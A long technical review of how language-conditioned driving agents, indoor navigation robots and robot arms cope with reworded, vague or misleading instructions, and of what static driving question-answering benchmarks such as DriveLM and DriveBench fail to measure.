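It is hard to estimate s for this experiment because Hamid and colleagues report no measure of spread and don't state how many routes they drove. When Shao and colleagues ran their best version of LMDrive three times, the driving score had a spread of 3.6 points on the Tiny routes and 2.3 on the long ones. With other pretrained language models inside LMDrive, the spread reached 5.3 and 3.8. Compared with these spreads, LMDrive's 15-point losses on the Tiny routes are probably too large to be chance, but its 5-point gain from paraphrase on the long routes could be chance. Fixing the random seed should reduce the spread, though it doesn't guarantee identical runs.

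On the Tiny routes, LMDrive scored 55.46 with paraphrased instructions, 55.22 with vague ones and 56.03 with misspelt ones. It would be odd for a missing direction and a spelling mistake to be equally harmful. Perhaps any departure from the original text lowers LMDrive's score by about 15 points, or perhaps the baseline run was unusually good.

The measured effect of paraphrase depends heavily on the baseline. Paraphrase would have lowered LMDrive's score by 5.2 points rather than 14.9 if the baseline were the 60.7 that Schmidt and colleagues got on the Tiny routes. Their 26.8 on the long routes is lower than LMDrive's score with any of the four template families. Their set-up was different, so these aren't corrected estimates.

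A different doubt about the BEVDriver baseline is that Hamid and colleagues may have reused the results published by Winter and colleagues. The driving score and route completion match the published figures to the last printed digit on both sets of routes. Two independent evaluations in CARLA are unlikely to agree so exactly, and LMDrive's baseline doesn't match its published scores. There is slight evidence against reuse, because Hamid and colleagues give an infraction score of 0.874 on the Tiny routes, where Winter and colleagues printed 0.87.

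If Hamid and colleagues did reuse the results, BEVDriver's runs with reworded instructions have no matching runs with the original instructions, and the differences include the effects of anything else that differed between the two laboratories. On their project page, they describe the changes as "attributable solely to instruction language". The paper's wording, "more directly attributable", is safer.

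Even a well-matched comparison can be hard to interpret. Winter and colleagues removed LangAuto's deliberately misleading instructions from the Tiny routes, which should have made driving easier. Instead, BEVDriver's driving score fell from 70.2 to 60.6, about as much as it fell with vague instructions in ICR-Drive. Winter and colleagues suspect that the agents do better when instructions arrive more often. If so, an altered instruction could affect an agent for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

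### Leaving the route or standing still

Hamid and colleagues classify route deviations, such as committing to the wrong turn, as active failures. They classify timeouts, such as hesitating at a junction or getting stuck, as passive failures.

On the long routes, misleading instructions mostly produced deviations, as vague ones did. For LMDrive, paraphrases and misspellings both led to a smaller share of deviations and a larger share of timeouts, which is consistent with its higher route completion.

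A new wording can increase timeouts without making the car more hesitant, because when fewer runs leave the route, traffic can block more of them. Suppose that 60 out of 100 runs leave the route and traffic blocks a fifth of the remaining 40, causing eight timeouts. If a new wording cuts the deviations to 30 and traffic blocks a fifth of the remaining 70, there will be 14 timeouts. Winter and colleagues list blocked roads among the things that make LangAuto scores less reliable.

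BEVDriver's infraction score rose with every family on the long routes, which Hamid and colleagues attribute to its shorter runs. Shorter runs can raise the score, but they don't explain the whole rise. With paraphrases, BEVDriver drove about three quarters of its baseline distance. At an unchanged rate of infractions per metre, that would have raised its score from 0.820 to about 0.86, but the score rose to 0.957.

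In the template results, LMDrive's infraction score rose by at most 0.010, even though its completion fell by up to 29 points. The large rises occurred only with the agent whose baseline may come from another laboratory.

Comparing the altered conditions with each other avoids that problem. With GPT-4o's paraphrases and misspellings, BEVDriver completed about 50% of the long routes and had infraction scores of 0.882 and 0.821, respectively. With vague and misleading instructions, it completed 35% and 30% and scored 0.985 and 0.936. The shorter runs had fewer penalties, so a higher infraction score is not evidence that an agent has become more careful.

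### Vague and contradictory instructions

Hamid and colleagues class vague instructions as goal-preserving, along with paraphrases and misspellings. That is reasonable when the instruction omits only a distance and there is one junction ahead, but hard to defend when it omits the word "left". "Make a turn up ahead" still has the same goal in the benchmark's route file, but the agent can't see that file, so even an agent that understood language perfectly would have to guess. On a route with three such turns and two possible directions at each, it would get all of them right one time in eight.

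Some of the vague sentences may suggest a different manoeuvre. In one of the pictured runs, a sentence beginning "Continue in" replaces "Next T-junction, turn right." An agent that then drives on has arguably understood the new sentence well.

The losses from ambiguity therefore reflect both the agent's errors and details missing from the instructions, so we can't use their size to measure how often the agents misread a sentence. The losses still matter in practice, because passengers do leave out details, and a good agent might slow down or ask. The supplement describes the danger as a silent failure, in which the car picks a plausible wrong exit and shows no sign of doubt.

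Obeying a contradictory instruction is probably not a misreading. If a passenger says "Override: turn right instead" and the car turns right, it has read the sentence correctly. LangAuto counts this as a failure only because its stored route goes left. In the published examples, the new sentence replaces the original, so the agent never receives the word "left" and has no other source for the route. It could score well only by ignoring its instructions or by luck.

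LMDrive was trained to ignore misleading instructions only when the road or the traffic rules made them impossible or illegal. This training did not cover an instruction to turn right at an ordinary junction, which is both possible and legal.

It is also unclear whether the agents followed the misleading instructions. According to the main paper, the instructions overrode the navigation goal and made the cars leave their routes. The supplement, however, reports that LMDrive's infraction score barely changed on the Tiny routes, and concludes that LMDrive avoided the contradictory manoeuvres but then failed to complete the route. The infraction score can't support that conclusion, because a wrong turn carries no penalty of its own, so a car that turned right as instructed and hit nothing would have had the same score.

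On the long routes, misleading templates lowered LMDrive's score by only 4.40 points, less than vague ones did. With the misleading templates, it completed 40% of the distance, compared with 44% normally. A car that followed every contradictory turn instruction would have left each route at the first one. Perhaps many of the altered instructions didn't concern turns, or perhaps the direction given in an instruction often had little effect on LMDrive's driving. The second explanation fits tests by You and colleagues, in which LMDrive never followed both instructions of an opposed pair.

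In Xie and colleagues' test, an agent should refuse an instruction when it is dangerous, rather than when it disagrees with a stored route. On 150 CARLA routes, they give an unsafe instruction just as a hazard appears. The same instruction could be harmless elsewhere, so the agent has to judge it against the scene. The best version of SimLingo had 60 collisions in this test. Their own model, which first decides whether to follow the instruction at once, follow it cautiously or override it, had 38. Since an agent that ignored every instruction would look safe here, they test obedience separately on routes without traffic.

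### Commands that no road allows

Researchers tested driving agents with wrong commands before the current language-conditioned agents existed. *Evaluating Robustness over High Level Driving Instruction for Autonomous Driving* (Carton, Filliat and colleagues, 2021) tested five agents that took commands from a fixed list. Each short run started just before a junction with one direction missing. Each agent received a command to take the missing direction in half of its 60 runs. In the other half, the command stayed at "follow lane", as if the navigation system had failed to detect the junction.

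A human driver might reasonably stop before the junction or choose one of the available roads, so Carton and colleagues accepted either. They counted a run as unsafe if the car hit something, left the road or stopped in the middle of the junction. There was no other traffic, and the town and weather had appeared in training.

| Agent | Ordinary routes finished, training conditions | Unsafe, missing direction commanded | Unsafe, "follow lane" |
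|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | 100% | 15 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| MaRLn | 100% | 13 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Labelled images | 100% | 19 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Camera images | 82% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Camera images and labelling task | 90% | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Learning by Cheating copied an expert, and the other four learned by trial and error. Carton and colleagues trained the last three themselves. One of these received images in which the simulator had labelled every pixel as road, lane marking and so on. It finished every ordinary route but behaved unsafely in 35 of the 60 runs with wrong commands. The safest agent received only camera images and was also trained to produce such labels.

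Carton and colleagues suggest that the agent with labelled images relied too heavily on lane markings. It normally began a turn as commanded and then lined itself up with the markings of the road it was joining, so when that road didn't exist, it had no markings to follow. Learning by Cheating behaved unsafely in all ten runs when commanded to go straight on at a T-junction, and usually hit whatever was in front of it. Its training examples contained no wrong commands, so it had never learned how to respond to one.

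These are explanations after the fact, based on one trained version of each agent. The experiment still shows how a wrong command can lead to a crash at the same junction, which ICR-Drive can't show. It is also relevant to designs in which a VLM chooses the manoeuvre and a separate planner carries it out, because if the VLM misreads the sentence, the planner receives a wrong command much like these.

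### Tiny and long routes compared

ICR-Drive is also the obvious place to look for support for the claim that misreadings compound, which Hamid and colleagues make but don't test. If each misreading made later ones more likely, one would expect rewording to do more damage on the long routes, with about 20 instructions each, than on the Tiny ones, with about five. The agents start from different baselines, so it is better to compare proportional changes in driving score. These are for the template variants:

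| Instructions | LMDrive, Tiny | LMDrive, long | BEVDriver, Tiny | BEVDriver, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −21% | +14% | −13% | −11% |
| Ambiguity | −22% | −20% | −14% | −36% |
| Noise | −20% | +26% | −1% | −13% |
| Misleading | −48% | −12% | −46% | −29% |

LMDrive lost proportionally less on the long routes in every family, both here and with GPT-4o. BEVDriver lost more on the long routes in two families here and in all four with GPT-4o. Its loss from vague instructions grew from 14% to 36%, which looks like the best evidence that errors compound.

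Accumulation alone would also produce a larger loss on a longer route, but a rough calculation can allow for this. Suppose that runs end at a constant rate of h failures per instruction, and that a route has n instructions. The average share of the route that the car completes is then

RC = 100 × (1 − e^(−hn)) / (hn)

Solving for h gives the failure rate that would produce each published route completion.

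| Agent and routes | Failures per 10 instructions, original | Failures per 10 instructions, vague | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive, Tiny | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| LMDrive, long | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| BEVDriver, Tiny | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| BEVDriver, long | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

For both agents, vague wording added fewer failures per instruction on the long routes than on the Tiny ones. A constant error rate can therefore explain BEVDriver's larger loss without compounding.

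Misreadings could still compound despite this result. The long routes cover different roads and traffic, and the program generated their variants separately. Some runs end for reasons unrelated to the instruction, and LMDrive completes less than half of a long route even with the original wording, which leaves less room for rewording to reduce completion. Pooling easy and hard routes could also hide a rise in the failure rate within each run. Above all, LangAuto usually ends a run before a first misreading can lead to a second.

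## Robots that walk to a goal or handle objects

Indoor navigation tests usually let a robot continue after a wrong turn until it chooses to stop or runs out of steps, so they are better than LangAuto for studying the effects of a first mistake. Tests of robot arms help show how failures add up over a series of instructions and whether the agent uses the words at all.

### Finding the way through a building

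In vision-and-language navigation, a robot receives an instruction such as "Leave the bedroom, turn right and stop by the sofa" and must follow it through an unfamiliar building. *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Taioli, Rosa and colleagues, 2024) describes the common simulated version, in which the robot sees through a camera and can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees or stop. The two main test sets, R2R-CE and RxR-CE, use scans of real interiors. Instructions average about 30 tokens in R2R-CE and about 110 in RxR-CE, and the robot gets the whole instruction at the start.

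A run succeeds if the robot stops within three metres of the goal. Oracle success is more lenient and counts any run that came within three metres at some point. A third measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), takes off credit for detours:

SPL = average of S × L / max(L, P)

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L is the length of the shortest route, and P is the distance the robot walked. If the goal is 10 metres away and the robot walks 20 metres to reach it, the robot scores 0.5. A robot that takes a wrong turn and finds its way back still counts as a success, but its SPL is lower.

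### Mistakes in the instruction

Taioli and colleagues altered R2R-CE instructions to contain mistakes a person might make, such as "left" for "right", "sofa" for "chair", or "bathroom" for a neighbouring bedroom. They then tested BEVBert, a leading navigation agent at the time, on the original and altered versions and compared its performance.

| Wrong words in the instruction | Fall in success rate |
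|---|---|
| One room | 6.66% |
| One object | 8.47% |
| One room and one object | 11.47% |
| One direction | 18.64% |
| One direction, one room and one object | 30.64% |

These decreases are percentage-point differences in the paper's formula but relative changes in its text, and the relative interpretation fits the other published figures better. If it is correct, and if the published success rate averages the original and altered runs, one wrong direction lowered BEVBert's success from roughly 58% to 48%.

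As with the contradictory instructions in ICR-Drive, a robot that obeys the wrong word has read its instruction correctly. Here, though, the rest of the instruction still describes the correct route and could reveal the mistake. In one example, the robot should go right and then turn left at a big clock, but the altered instruction sends it left instead of right. The robot never passes a clock but carries on and stops in the wrong place.

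The three kinds of mistake don't seem to make each other worse. If they acted independently, 0.8136 × 0.9153 × 0.9334 = 0.695 of the successes would survive all three, a fall of 30.5%. The measured fall is 30.64%. Room and object mistakes together did slightly less damage than the same calculation predicts. The comparison is rough because each row covers a different selection of routes. It also covers only mistakes by the speaker, so it doesn't show whether one mistake by the robot leads to another.

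Taioli and colleagues also trained a detector that compares the instruction with the images from the robot's journey. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 for instructions with all three mistakes but only 0.58 for a wrong direction, which was both the most damaging single mistake and the hardest to detect. A robot can notice that a sofa is missing, but a wrong "left" may lead to an ordinary corridor. *I2EDL* (2024) runs the detector during the journey, so that the robot can ask the user about suspicious words before it finishes. For instructions that are ambiguous rather than wrong, *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026) still describes the effect on performance as insufficiently quantified.

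### After the first wrong step

In *Verify then Steer*, Hou, Qi and colleagues (2026) investigated why robots that leave the route so often fail to return. They counted a deviation as starting at the first of three consecutive steps more than a metre from the reference path. They mainly analysed 100 failed runs by NaVIDA, a navigation agent built on a VLM.

To estimate how far through the instruction the model believed it was, they split each instruction into K parts and measured the share of the model's attention, p_j, that fell on each part j. (Attention is the weighting that a language model gives to different pieces of its input.) The average position is

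μ = p_1 × 0/(K − 1) + p_2 × 1/(K − 1) + … + p_K × (K − 1)/(K − 1)

This pointer is 0 if all the attention is on the first part of the instruction and 1 if it is all on the last. When the pointer was above 0.95, the robot had closed an average of 80% of its original distance to the goal in successful runs, but only 18% in failed runs. In the failed runs, the model was attending mostly to the end of the instruction while the robot was still far from the place described there.

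Hou and colleagues call this progress hallucination. In their example, the robot leaves its route because of an ambiguous "tan couch". It then mistakes similar-looking rooms for the dining room mentioned in the next part of the instruction, and finally obeys "Wait outside the house" while still indoors.

The researchers tested the explanation by replacing recent off-route images in the model's memory with plain grey ones. In over 91% of cases the pointer moved back, so the views from the wrong route had been pushing it forward. The driving studies don't measure this link, in which a wrong turn produces new views that then spoil later choices. The test isn't conclusive, because all 100 runs were failures, attention is an imperfect guide to what a model relies on, and grey images might pull the pointer back on a correct route too.

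The repair gives some further support. When NaVIDA is about to stop, a second program examines the model's internal state and estimates whether the run has failed. It sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, the method behind KnowNo. After an alarm, the robot must continue with some or all of its oldest images deleted.

| NaVIDA on R2R-CE | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.4% | 54.7% |
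| Alarm overrides the stop | 63.3% | 53.9% |
| Alarm, with a random share of old images deleted | 64.7% | 54.0% |
| Alarm, with a learned choice of share | 67.0% | 54.8% |

A second chance alone added 1.9 points, and changing the memory added up to 3.7 more, so the agent's record of its journey evidently helped keep it lost. The deletion seems to help by making the model act as if it were at an earlier point in the instruction. It doesn't work by removing the misleading images, because it starts with the oldest ones, which often come from the correct part of the route. The alarm caught only 47% of failures.

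Researchers can study the consequences of an error more cleanly by causing it themselves. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) pushes agents off course at the start of a run. The ScaleVLN agent kept following the wrong path, while an agent trained by trial and error turned back or adjusted its course. These are illustrated examples, so they don't show how often either response occurs.

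Stronger general-purpose models still make this kind of mistake. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) traces all 18 failures in one test run of an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5. In every failure, the agent chose to stop, and in 13 of them it had never come within three metres of the goal. In some failures, the instruction fitted several objects or openings, and the agent settled on the first or most prominent one. The agent failed on nine of the 18 routes in all three repetitions of the test, which suggests that something about those routes or their wording caused the failures, rather than chance.

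### Walking back

A robot that suspects a mistake can return to an earlier junction and choose again. Guo, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *BeliefNav*, built an agent that keeps this option open from the beginning of a run. It works roughly like this:

1. At each place it visits, the robot stores the directions it could take from there, with a score for how well each fits the instruction.
2. It maintains probabilities for two kinds of explanation. Either it is still on the route and has reached clause k of the instruction, or it left the route at place h while it was on clause k.
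3. When the robot turns or passes a doorway, half of the "still on the route" probability goes to a new explanation in which it has just made a mistake.
4. New images change these probabilities, depending on whether they match the clauses.
5. The robot then picks the best destination overall. If that is an untried direction at an earlier place, it walks back.

Guo and colleagues compared this agent with a simpler backtracking rule on 100 R2R-CE routes. They counted a deviation when the robot was more than one link from the reference route on a map of connected points, then checked whether it recovered within five moves.

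| Within five moves of the first deviation | Simple backtracking | BeliefNav |
|---|---|---|
| Back on the reference route | 4 of 53 runs | 13 of 49 runs |
| On the route or one link away | 20 of 53 runs | 25 of 49 runs |

The difference in the first row is 19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 32. The second row shows no clear difference, but a robot one link away may be on the wrong side of a doorway. Even with the better method, nearly three quarters of the robots that left the route weren't back on it after five moves. *Bridging the 2D-3D Gap* (2026) reports that its agent triggered backtracking in 19.0% of RxR-CE runs and that 26.8% of those runs succeeded, which is a similar rate on a different measure.

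Tracking possible mistakes raised BeliefNav's overall success only from 47% to 50%, while SPL (success weighted by path length) fell from 31.1% to 29.8%. Walking back lengthens the route and can undo a correct decision. In one run, the robot was 2.65 metres from the goal, close enough to succeed, when the part of the system that handles stopping sent it back to an earlier place, and it finished 9.41 metres away.

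Returning to the right spot doesn't help if the robot makes the same choice again. *Uni-LaViRA* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the agent a record of the failed path to use in planning after it has walked back. The researchers' earlier system discarded this record and often repeated its mistakes.

### Five tasks in a row

CALVIN is a simulated test in which a robot arm at a desk receives up to five instructions in a row, such as to open a drawer or move a block. The sequence ends at the first instruction the arm fails to complete.

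Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, turned a range of VLMs into arm controllers by adding a small network that outputs movements. They ran each controller on 1,000 chains in a setting absent from its training data. The table gives their results for a controller based on Qwen3VL-2B, a small open model, and for OpenVLA, an older VLA. Dividing each task's rate by the previous task's rate gives the success rate among the chains that reached that task.

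| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B, all chains | 94.3% | 88.2% | 83.1% | 77.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3VL-2B, chains that reached the task | 94.3% | 93.5% | 94.2% | 93.4% | 91.5% |
| OpenVLA, all chains | 79.2% | 64.4% | 49.9% | 36.8% | 24.5% |
| OpenVLA, chains that reached the task | 79.2% | 81.3% | 77.5% | 73.7% | 66.6% |

For Qwen3VL-2B, the fall from 94.3% to 71.0% comes mostly from the same small risk of failure recurring at every task. If each task succeeded 94.3% of the time, 0.943⁵ = 74.6% of chains would be complete after five tasks, which accounts for about 20 of the 23 points. The dip at the fifth task is small, though slightly larger than chance would usually produce in 776 chains.

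OpenVLA's success rate falls further, from about 80% on the first two tasks to 67% on the last. This looks like compounding, in which one error makes later ones more likely, but a failed task can't be the cause because every chain that reached task 5 had completed the previous four. Completing those tasks may have left the arm or the objects in positions unlike those in OpenVLA's training data. Later tasks may also be harder on average.

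A chain of tasks that stops at the first failure can't show whether a robot that fails one task is more likely to fail the next. It also hides small errors within a task, because an arm that fumbles a block and then picks it up counts the same as one that picks it up on the first try.

### Arms that follow the scene

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) found that navigation agents respond to changes in the instruction, the current view and the stored images, and don't depend on any one of them alone. Many robot arms rely less on the instruction.

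The best-known evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which leading VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave these models a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, did about as well as before on tasks that involve picking out an object, and did much worse only on long tasks. When the researchers instead asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the models typically went for the original object. One model, told to pick up the butter, picked up the alphabet soup.

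In Fei and colleagues' tests, rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 15.6 points and π0's by 33.2. Rewording would not have affected a model that ignored instructions completely, so these results don't support their claim that the models tend to do so.

Whether a robot arm needs the instruction depends on the scene. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaces every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something". With an added method for steering its actions, π0 succeeded in 96.2% of the object tasks but only 5.4% of the LIBERO-Goal tasks. In the object tasks, the arrangement on the table is enough to identify the task the arm has learned. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share the same arrangement, so only the instruction identifies the right one.

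Renz and colleagues diagnosed the same problem in driving, where each training scene had a single correct path. Repetitive wording in the instructions may add to it. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA training data that found fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90% largely to memorised links between scenes and movements. Its tests change the objects, their positions, the wording or the task itself, and the official protocol averages the four results, according to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026). This average can mislead because an arm that ignores the instruction may fail when the task changes, yet do well when only the wording changes and so appear to understand language.

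Success on reworded instructions varies widely among more recent arms. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), it ranged from 51.16% to 82.24% across models that had not trained on the paraphrases. In *RoboSeed* (2026), an arm succeeded on 83.86% of LIBERO-Plus's 1,537 language variants. These scores don't show whether an arm used the instructions, so Fei and colleagues also changed the requested object.

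### The right object and a failed grasp

An arm can also choose correctly and still fail. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, measured this with 50 simulated tasks, most of them variations on putting one object on another. They recorded whether the gripper came close to the correct object at any moment, which they call a correct intention, then whether it grasped the object and whether it completed the task. These are the results for π0 after further training on data from the same type of robot:

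| Tasks | Correct intention | Grasp | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole test | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Original simple tasks | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Instructions with an added "not" or "don't" | 71.9% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| Object described by a hint, with distracting objects nearby | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |

On average, the arm failed in about 70% of runs but missed the correct object altogether in only 15.5% of runs. More than three quarters of the failures therefore came after the arm had approached the correct object.

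The intention measure is lenient, however. The arm only has to pass near the object once, and the measure doesn't cover the destination. The original scenes contain only the object and its destination, so a model could reach for the right object with little understanding of the instruction. When there were other objects to choose from, as in the last row, intention fell below 40%. When the target was a carton of orange juice with an orange beside it, all the models often disturbed the wrong object.

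Intention and execution aren't fully separate either. Fang and colleagues replaced some object names with descriptions, such as "a purple object" for an eggplant. π0 approached the correct object only 3.5 points less often, but its grasping rate fell by 21.2 points. The new wording somehow disturbed a hand movement that should have been the same. Similarly, the paraphrase in ICR-Drive changed how sharply a car steered but not which exit it took.

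### What carries over to driving

Failures add up over a long route as they do over a CALVIN chain. Progress hallucination could plausibly affect cars too, since streets can look alike and LMDrive also keeps recent images in memory. A car may even be less able to notice the error. The indoor robot has the whole instruction from the start, including landmarks that should appear later, whereas LangAuto supplies one short instruction at a time, and one such as "Turn left at the next junction" fits almost any road.

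Indoor robots and cars both take some actions they can't undo, but at different points. The indoor robot's final action is the decision to stop, which an alarm can check while nothing is moving. A car takes an action it can't undo each time it enters a junction, often at speed.

The biggest difference between these robots and cars is how much time they have. BeliefNav needs about 30 seconds for each decision, mostly because the prototype describes its images one by one. This delay does no harm in an empty building, but a car at 30 km/h would travel 250 metres in that time. *AVERT-VLN* (2026) uses a monitor that pauses the robot when it seems lost and asks a person for guidance. A car can do this only after finding somewhere safe to stop. A robot arm can usually try again after missing a block, as long as the block stays where it is, but a car that misses its exit needs another route.

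## What a static question-answering test measures and leaves out

A static question-answering test can show a good deal about what a model recognises and how it interprets words, but it shows very little of what happens after the model misreads an instruction.

### One question, from picture to average

DriveLM is a good historical example, partly because later benchmarks reuse its questions. Sima, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *DriveLM*, built one half from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and the other half in CARLA. A question goes through six stages:

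1. Annotators choose key frames from the nuScenes recordings, then the objects that matter in each frame. In CARLA, a rule-based expert drives, and a program picks out the moments when the expert's decision changes, for example from accelerating to braking.
2. The question comes from a template. One template is "In this scenario, what are safe actions to take for the ego vehicle?" (The ego vehicle is the car carrying the cameras.)
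3. An annotator writes the reference answer, or skips the question if it doesn't suit the frame. Checkers inspect a tenth of each batch and send the whole batch back if too many answers are poor. In CARLA, a program fills in the answers from the simulator's internal data.
4. The model receives the picture and the question. It can also receive its own answers to earlier questions about the same frame.
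5. A measure called SPICE compares the structure of the model's answer with that of the reference. Separately, ChatGPT-3.5 reads the question and both answers and returns a number.
6. The scores for all the questions go into an average.

On the nuScenes half of DriveLM, the team's own model, DriveLM-Agent, averaged 72.5 when ChatGPT-3.5 scored its answers and 49.5 on SPICE. BLIP-2, the general-purpose VLM it is built on, averaged 45.2 and 7.7. Some of that gap, especially on SPICE, probably arises because DriveLM-Agent learned how DriveLM's annotators phrase things.

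Suppose the frame shows a junction where the passenger wants to turn left. In an example from Sima and colleagues, the model's list of safe actions includes both turning right and turning left. That list may well be correct, but it doesn't show which turn the passenger asked for. In a later question, the model has to predict the car's behaviour. A program produces the reference answer by sorting the car's recorded motion into five classes of steering and five of speed, so the right answer is whatever the driver did.

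The nuScenes half has about 91 questions per frame, which means that its 440,000 or so questions cover fewer than 5,000 moments.

### Multiple choice and judging models

Newer tests rely less on word overlap. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) scored multiple-choice questions from the French driving theory test by exact match and used a GPT-4 judge for open answers about nuScenes scenes. They accepted distance estimates within 25% of the true value.

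A judging model can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words, but its scores depend on the information it is given. In one example from *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025), the judge gave an answer 86 out of 100 when it had only the marking scheme and the reference answer. It gave the same answer 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had both the question and a description of the object.

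### The missed left turn as a test item

| What a static test leaves out | How this affects the missed left turn |
|---|---|
| Views that follow the agent's own mistakes | The frames come from expert driving, so none shows the road beyond the missed turn |
| Any link between one situation and the next | The model answers "go straight", and the next frame still comes from a car that turned left |
| The importance of the moment | The junction counts as much as a frame of empty road |
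| The step from answer to action | The model answers "turn left", but its planner might hold the wheel straight |
| Timing and delay | "Turn left" earns the point even if the answer would have come after the junction |
| Consequences | A wrong answer costs one mark and leaves the rest of the route intact |
| An instruction to carry out | The question asks what is safe or what will happen, and the passenger's sentence appears nowhere |

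Giving every question equal weight can make a large difference to the score. At 30 km/h, a 400-metre route takes 48 seconds. If a test has one question for each second and the model is wrong only at the junction, it scores 47 out of 48, or 98%. A car that makes the same mistake 160 metres into the route gets a driving score of 40. DriveLM's CARLA frames avoid the emptiest stretches of road, but a question about braking behind a bus still counts as much as one about choosing the exit.

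Delay can be just as serious. DriveLM-Agent processed 0.16 frames per second, or about one every six seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels 52 metres in that time. The model's score would have been the same if it had answered instantly.

DriveLM lets one wrong answer affect another, because the model's earlier answers about a frame become part of its later questions. The effect was small. When Sima and colleagues substituted the correct earlier answers, the average score ChatGPT-3.5 gave DriveLM-Agent's answers rose only from 72.5 to 72.9. The answers also don't carry over to the next frame.

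Sima and colleagues list nine representative question types, which make up about 60% of the questions on perception, prediction and planning. None of the nine contains a request from a passenger.

Better question sets could narrow several of these gaps by including pictures from wrong roads, giving junctions more weight, using short clips and putting an instruction in every question. But if the pictures are fixed, the model's answers can't change what it sees next, so the test can't show whether the car would have made the turn.

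### Good answers to black pictures

Other problems come from carelessly built question sets, which their makers can fix. Xie, Kong and colleagues found that "Going Straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6% of DriveLM's multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour. A model that always gives this answer would score about 78.6% on those questions but miss every left turn.

For their own benchmark, DriveBench, which appeared at the ICCV conference in 2025, they chose 200 DriveLM frames with a more even spread of answers. They put 1,261 questions to twelve VLMs under three conditions: with clean images, with 15 kinds of corruption such as fog or a failed camera, and with completely black images, so that only the text was left. These are marks out of 100 from a GPT-3.5 judge, as published in January 2025:

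| Model and type of question | Clean | Corrupted | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o, prediction | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| DriveLM-Agent, planning | 68.7 | 67.6 | 65.2 |
| DriveLM-Agent, prediction | 44.3 | 39.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B, planning | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B, prediction | 49.4 | 43.5 | 5.6 |

GPT-4o lost almost nothing when it could see nothing. Many planning questions evidently have sensible answers that fit almost any street, such as keeping a safe distance. Xie, Kong and colleagues write that the text-only marks stay close to the clean ones across tasks and models, but the table shows that this is too strong. On prediction questions, DriveLM-Agent and the larger Qwen2-VL collapsed without a picture. (There were only 61 of these questions.)

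Multiple-choice accuracy can also reflect both perception and guessing. On perception questions with three options, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with the picture and 59.5% without it. Qwen2-VL 72B's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without the picture. The questions name a camera and a position in the image, which can be enough for a good guess about how an object is moving. People who saw the pictures scored 93.3%.

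The behaviour questions are weaker evidence of shortcuts. They have four options, and GPT-4o scored 25.5% with the picture and 24.0% without it, both about the same as guessing. If a model can't answer a question even with the picture, blacking out the picture won't lower its score much. A single frame may not contain the answer anyway, since a turning car can look much like one going straight unless its indicator is lit.

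All these models are old now, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The questions still have the same fault, but evaluators can easily check for it by running every question without the picture and reporting that score next to the ordinary one.

In October 2026 Mammen and colleagues tested five newer models of up to about ten billion parameters on images degraded by glare, fog, motion blur or a partly covered lens. They did not test the models on the question text alone. On the driving theory questions, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. On the nuScenes questions, which involve counting and locating objects, glare cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%. The theory questions may depend more on knowledge of driving than on image details.

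The study reports that Qwen3.5-9B's calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose from 49.5 points on clean pictures to 63.4 with glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence barely changed, from about 92% to 93%. An agent that asks for help only when it is unsure would then have had no more reason to ask when there was glare.

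### Qwen-Drive-1.0

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues made three criticisms of existing driving question sets in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (September 2026). Many reference answers depend on information that isn't in the picture. Scores based on text similarity reward a model for matching the wording of the reference. The questions are often too specific, such as asking for the exact number of pedestrians nearby, or too general, such as asking for a description of the scene.

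The team therefore chose sets that use multiple choice or a judging model. They also replaced the official judge for one of them, LingoQA, because they found it lenient and inconsistent. Their model combines a four-billion-parameter VLM with a separate planner that produces the path. The table compares it with Qwen3.5-4B, the VLM they started from, and with Alpamayo 1.5.

| Question set | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen-Drive-1.0 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
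|---|---|---|---|
| LingoQA (free-form driving questions) | 70.4 | 77.8 | 64.0 |
| VLADBench (detailed driving skills) | 65.4 | 66.5 | 9.1 |
| SURDS (spatial reasoning) | 53.0 | 66.1 | 3.1 |
| WaymoQA (safety-critical situations) | 67.1 | 74.5 | 44.4 |
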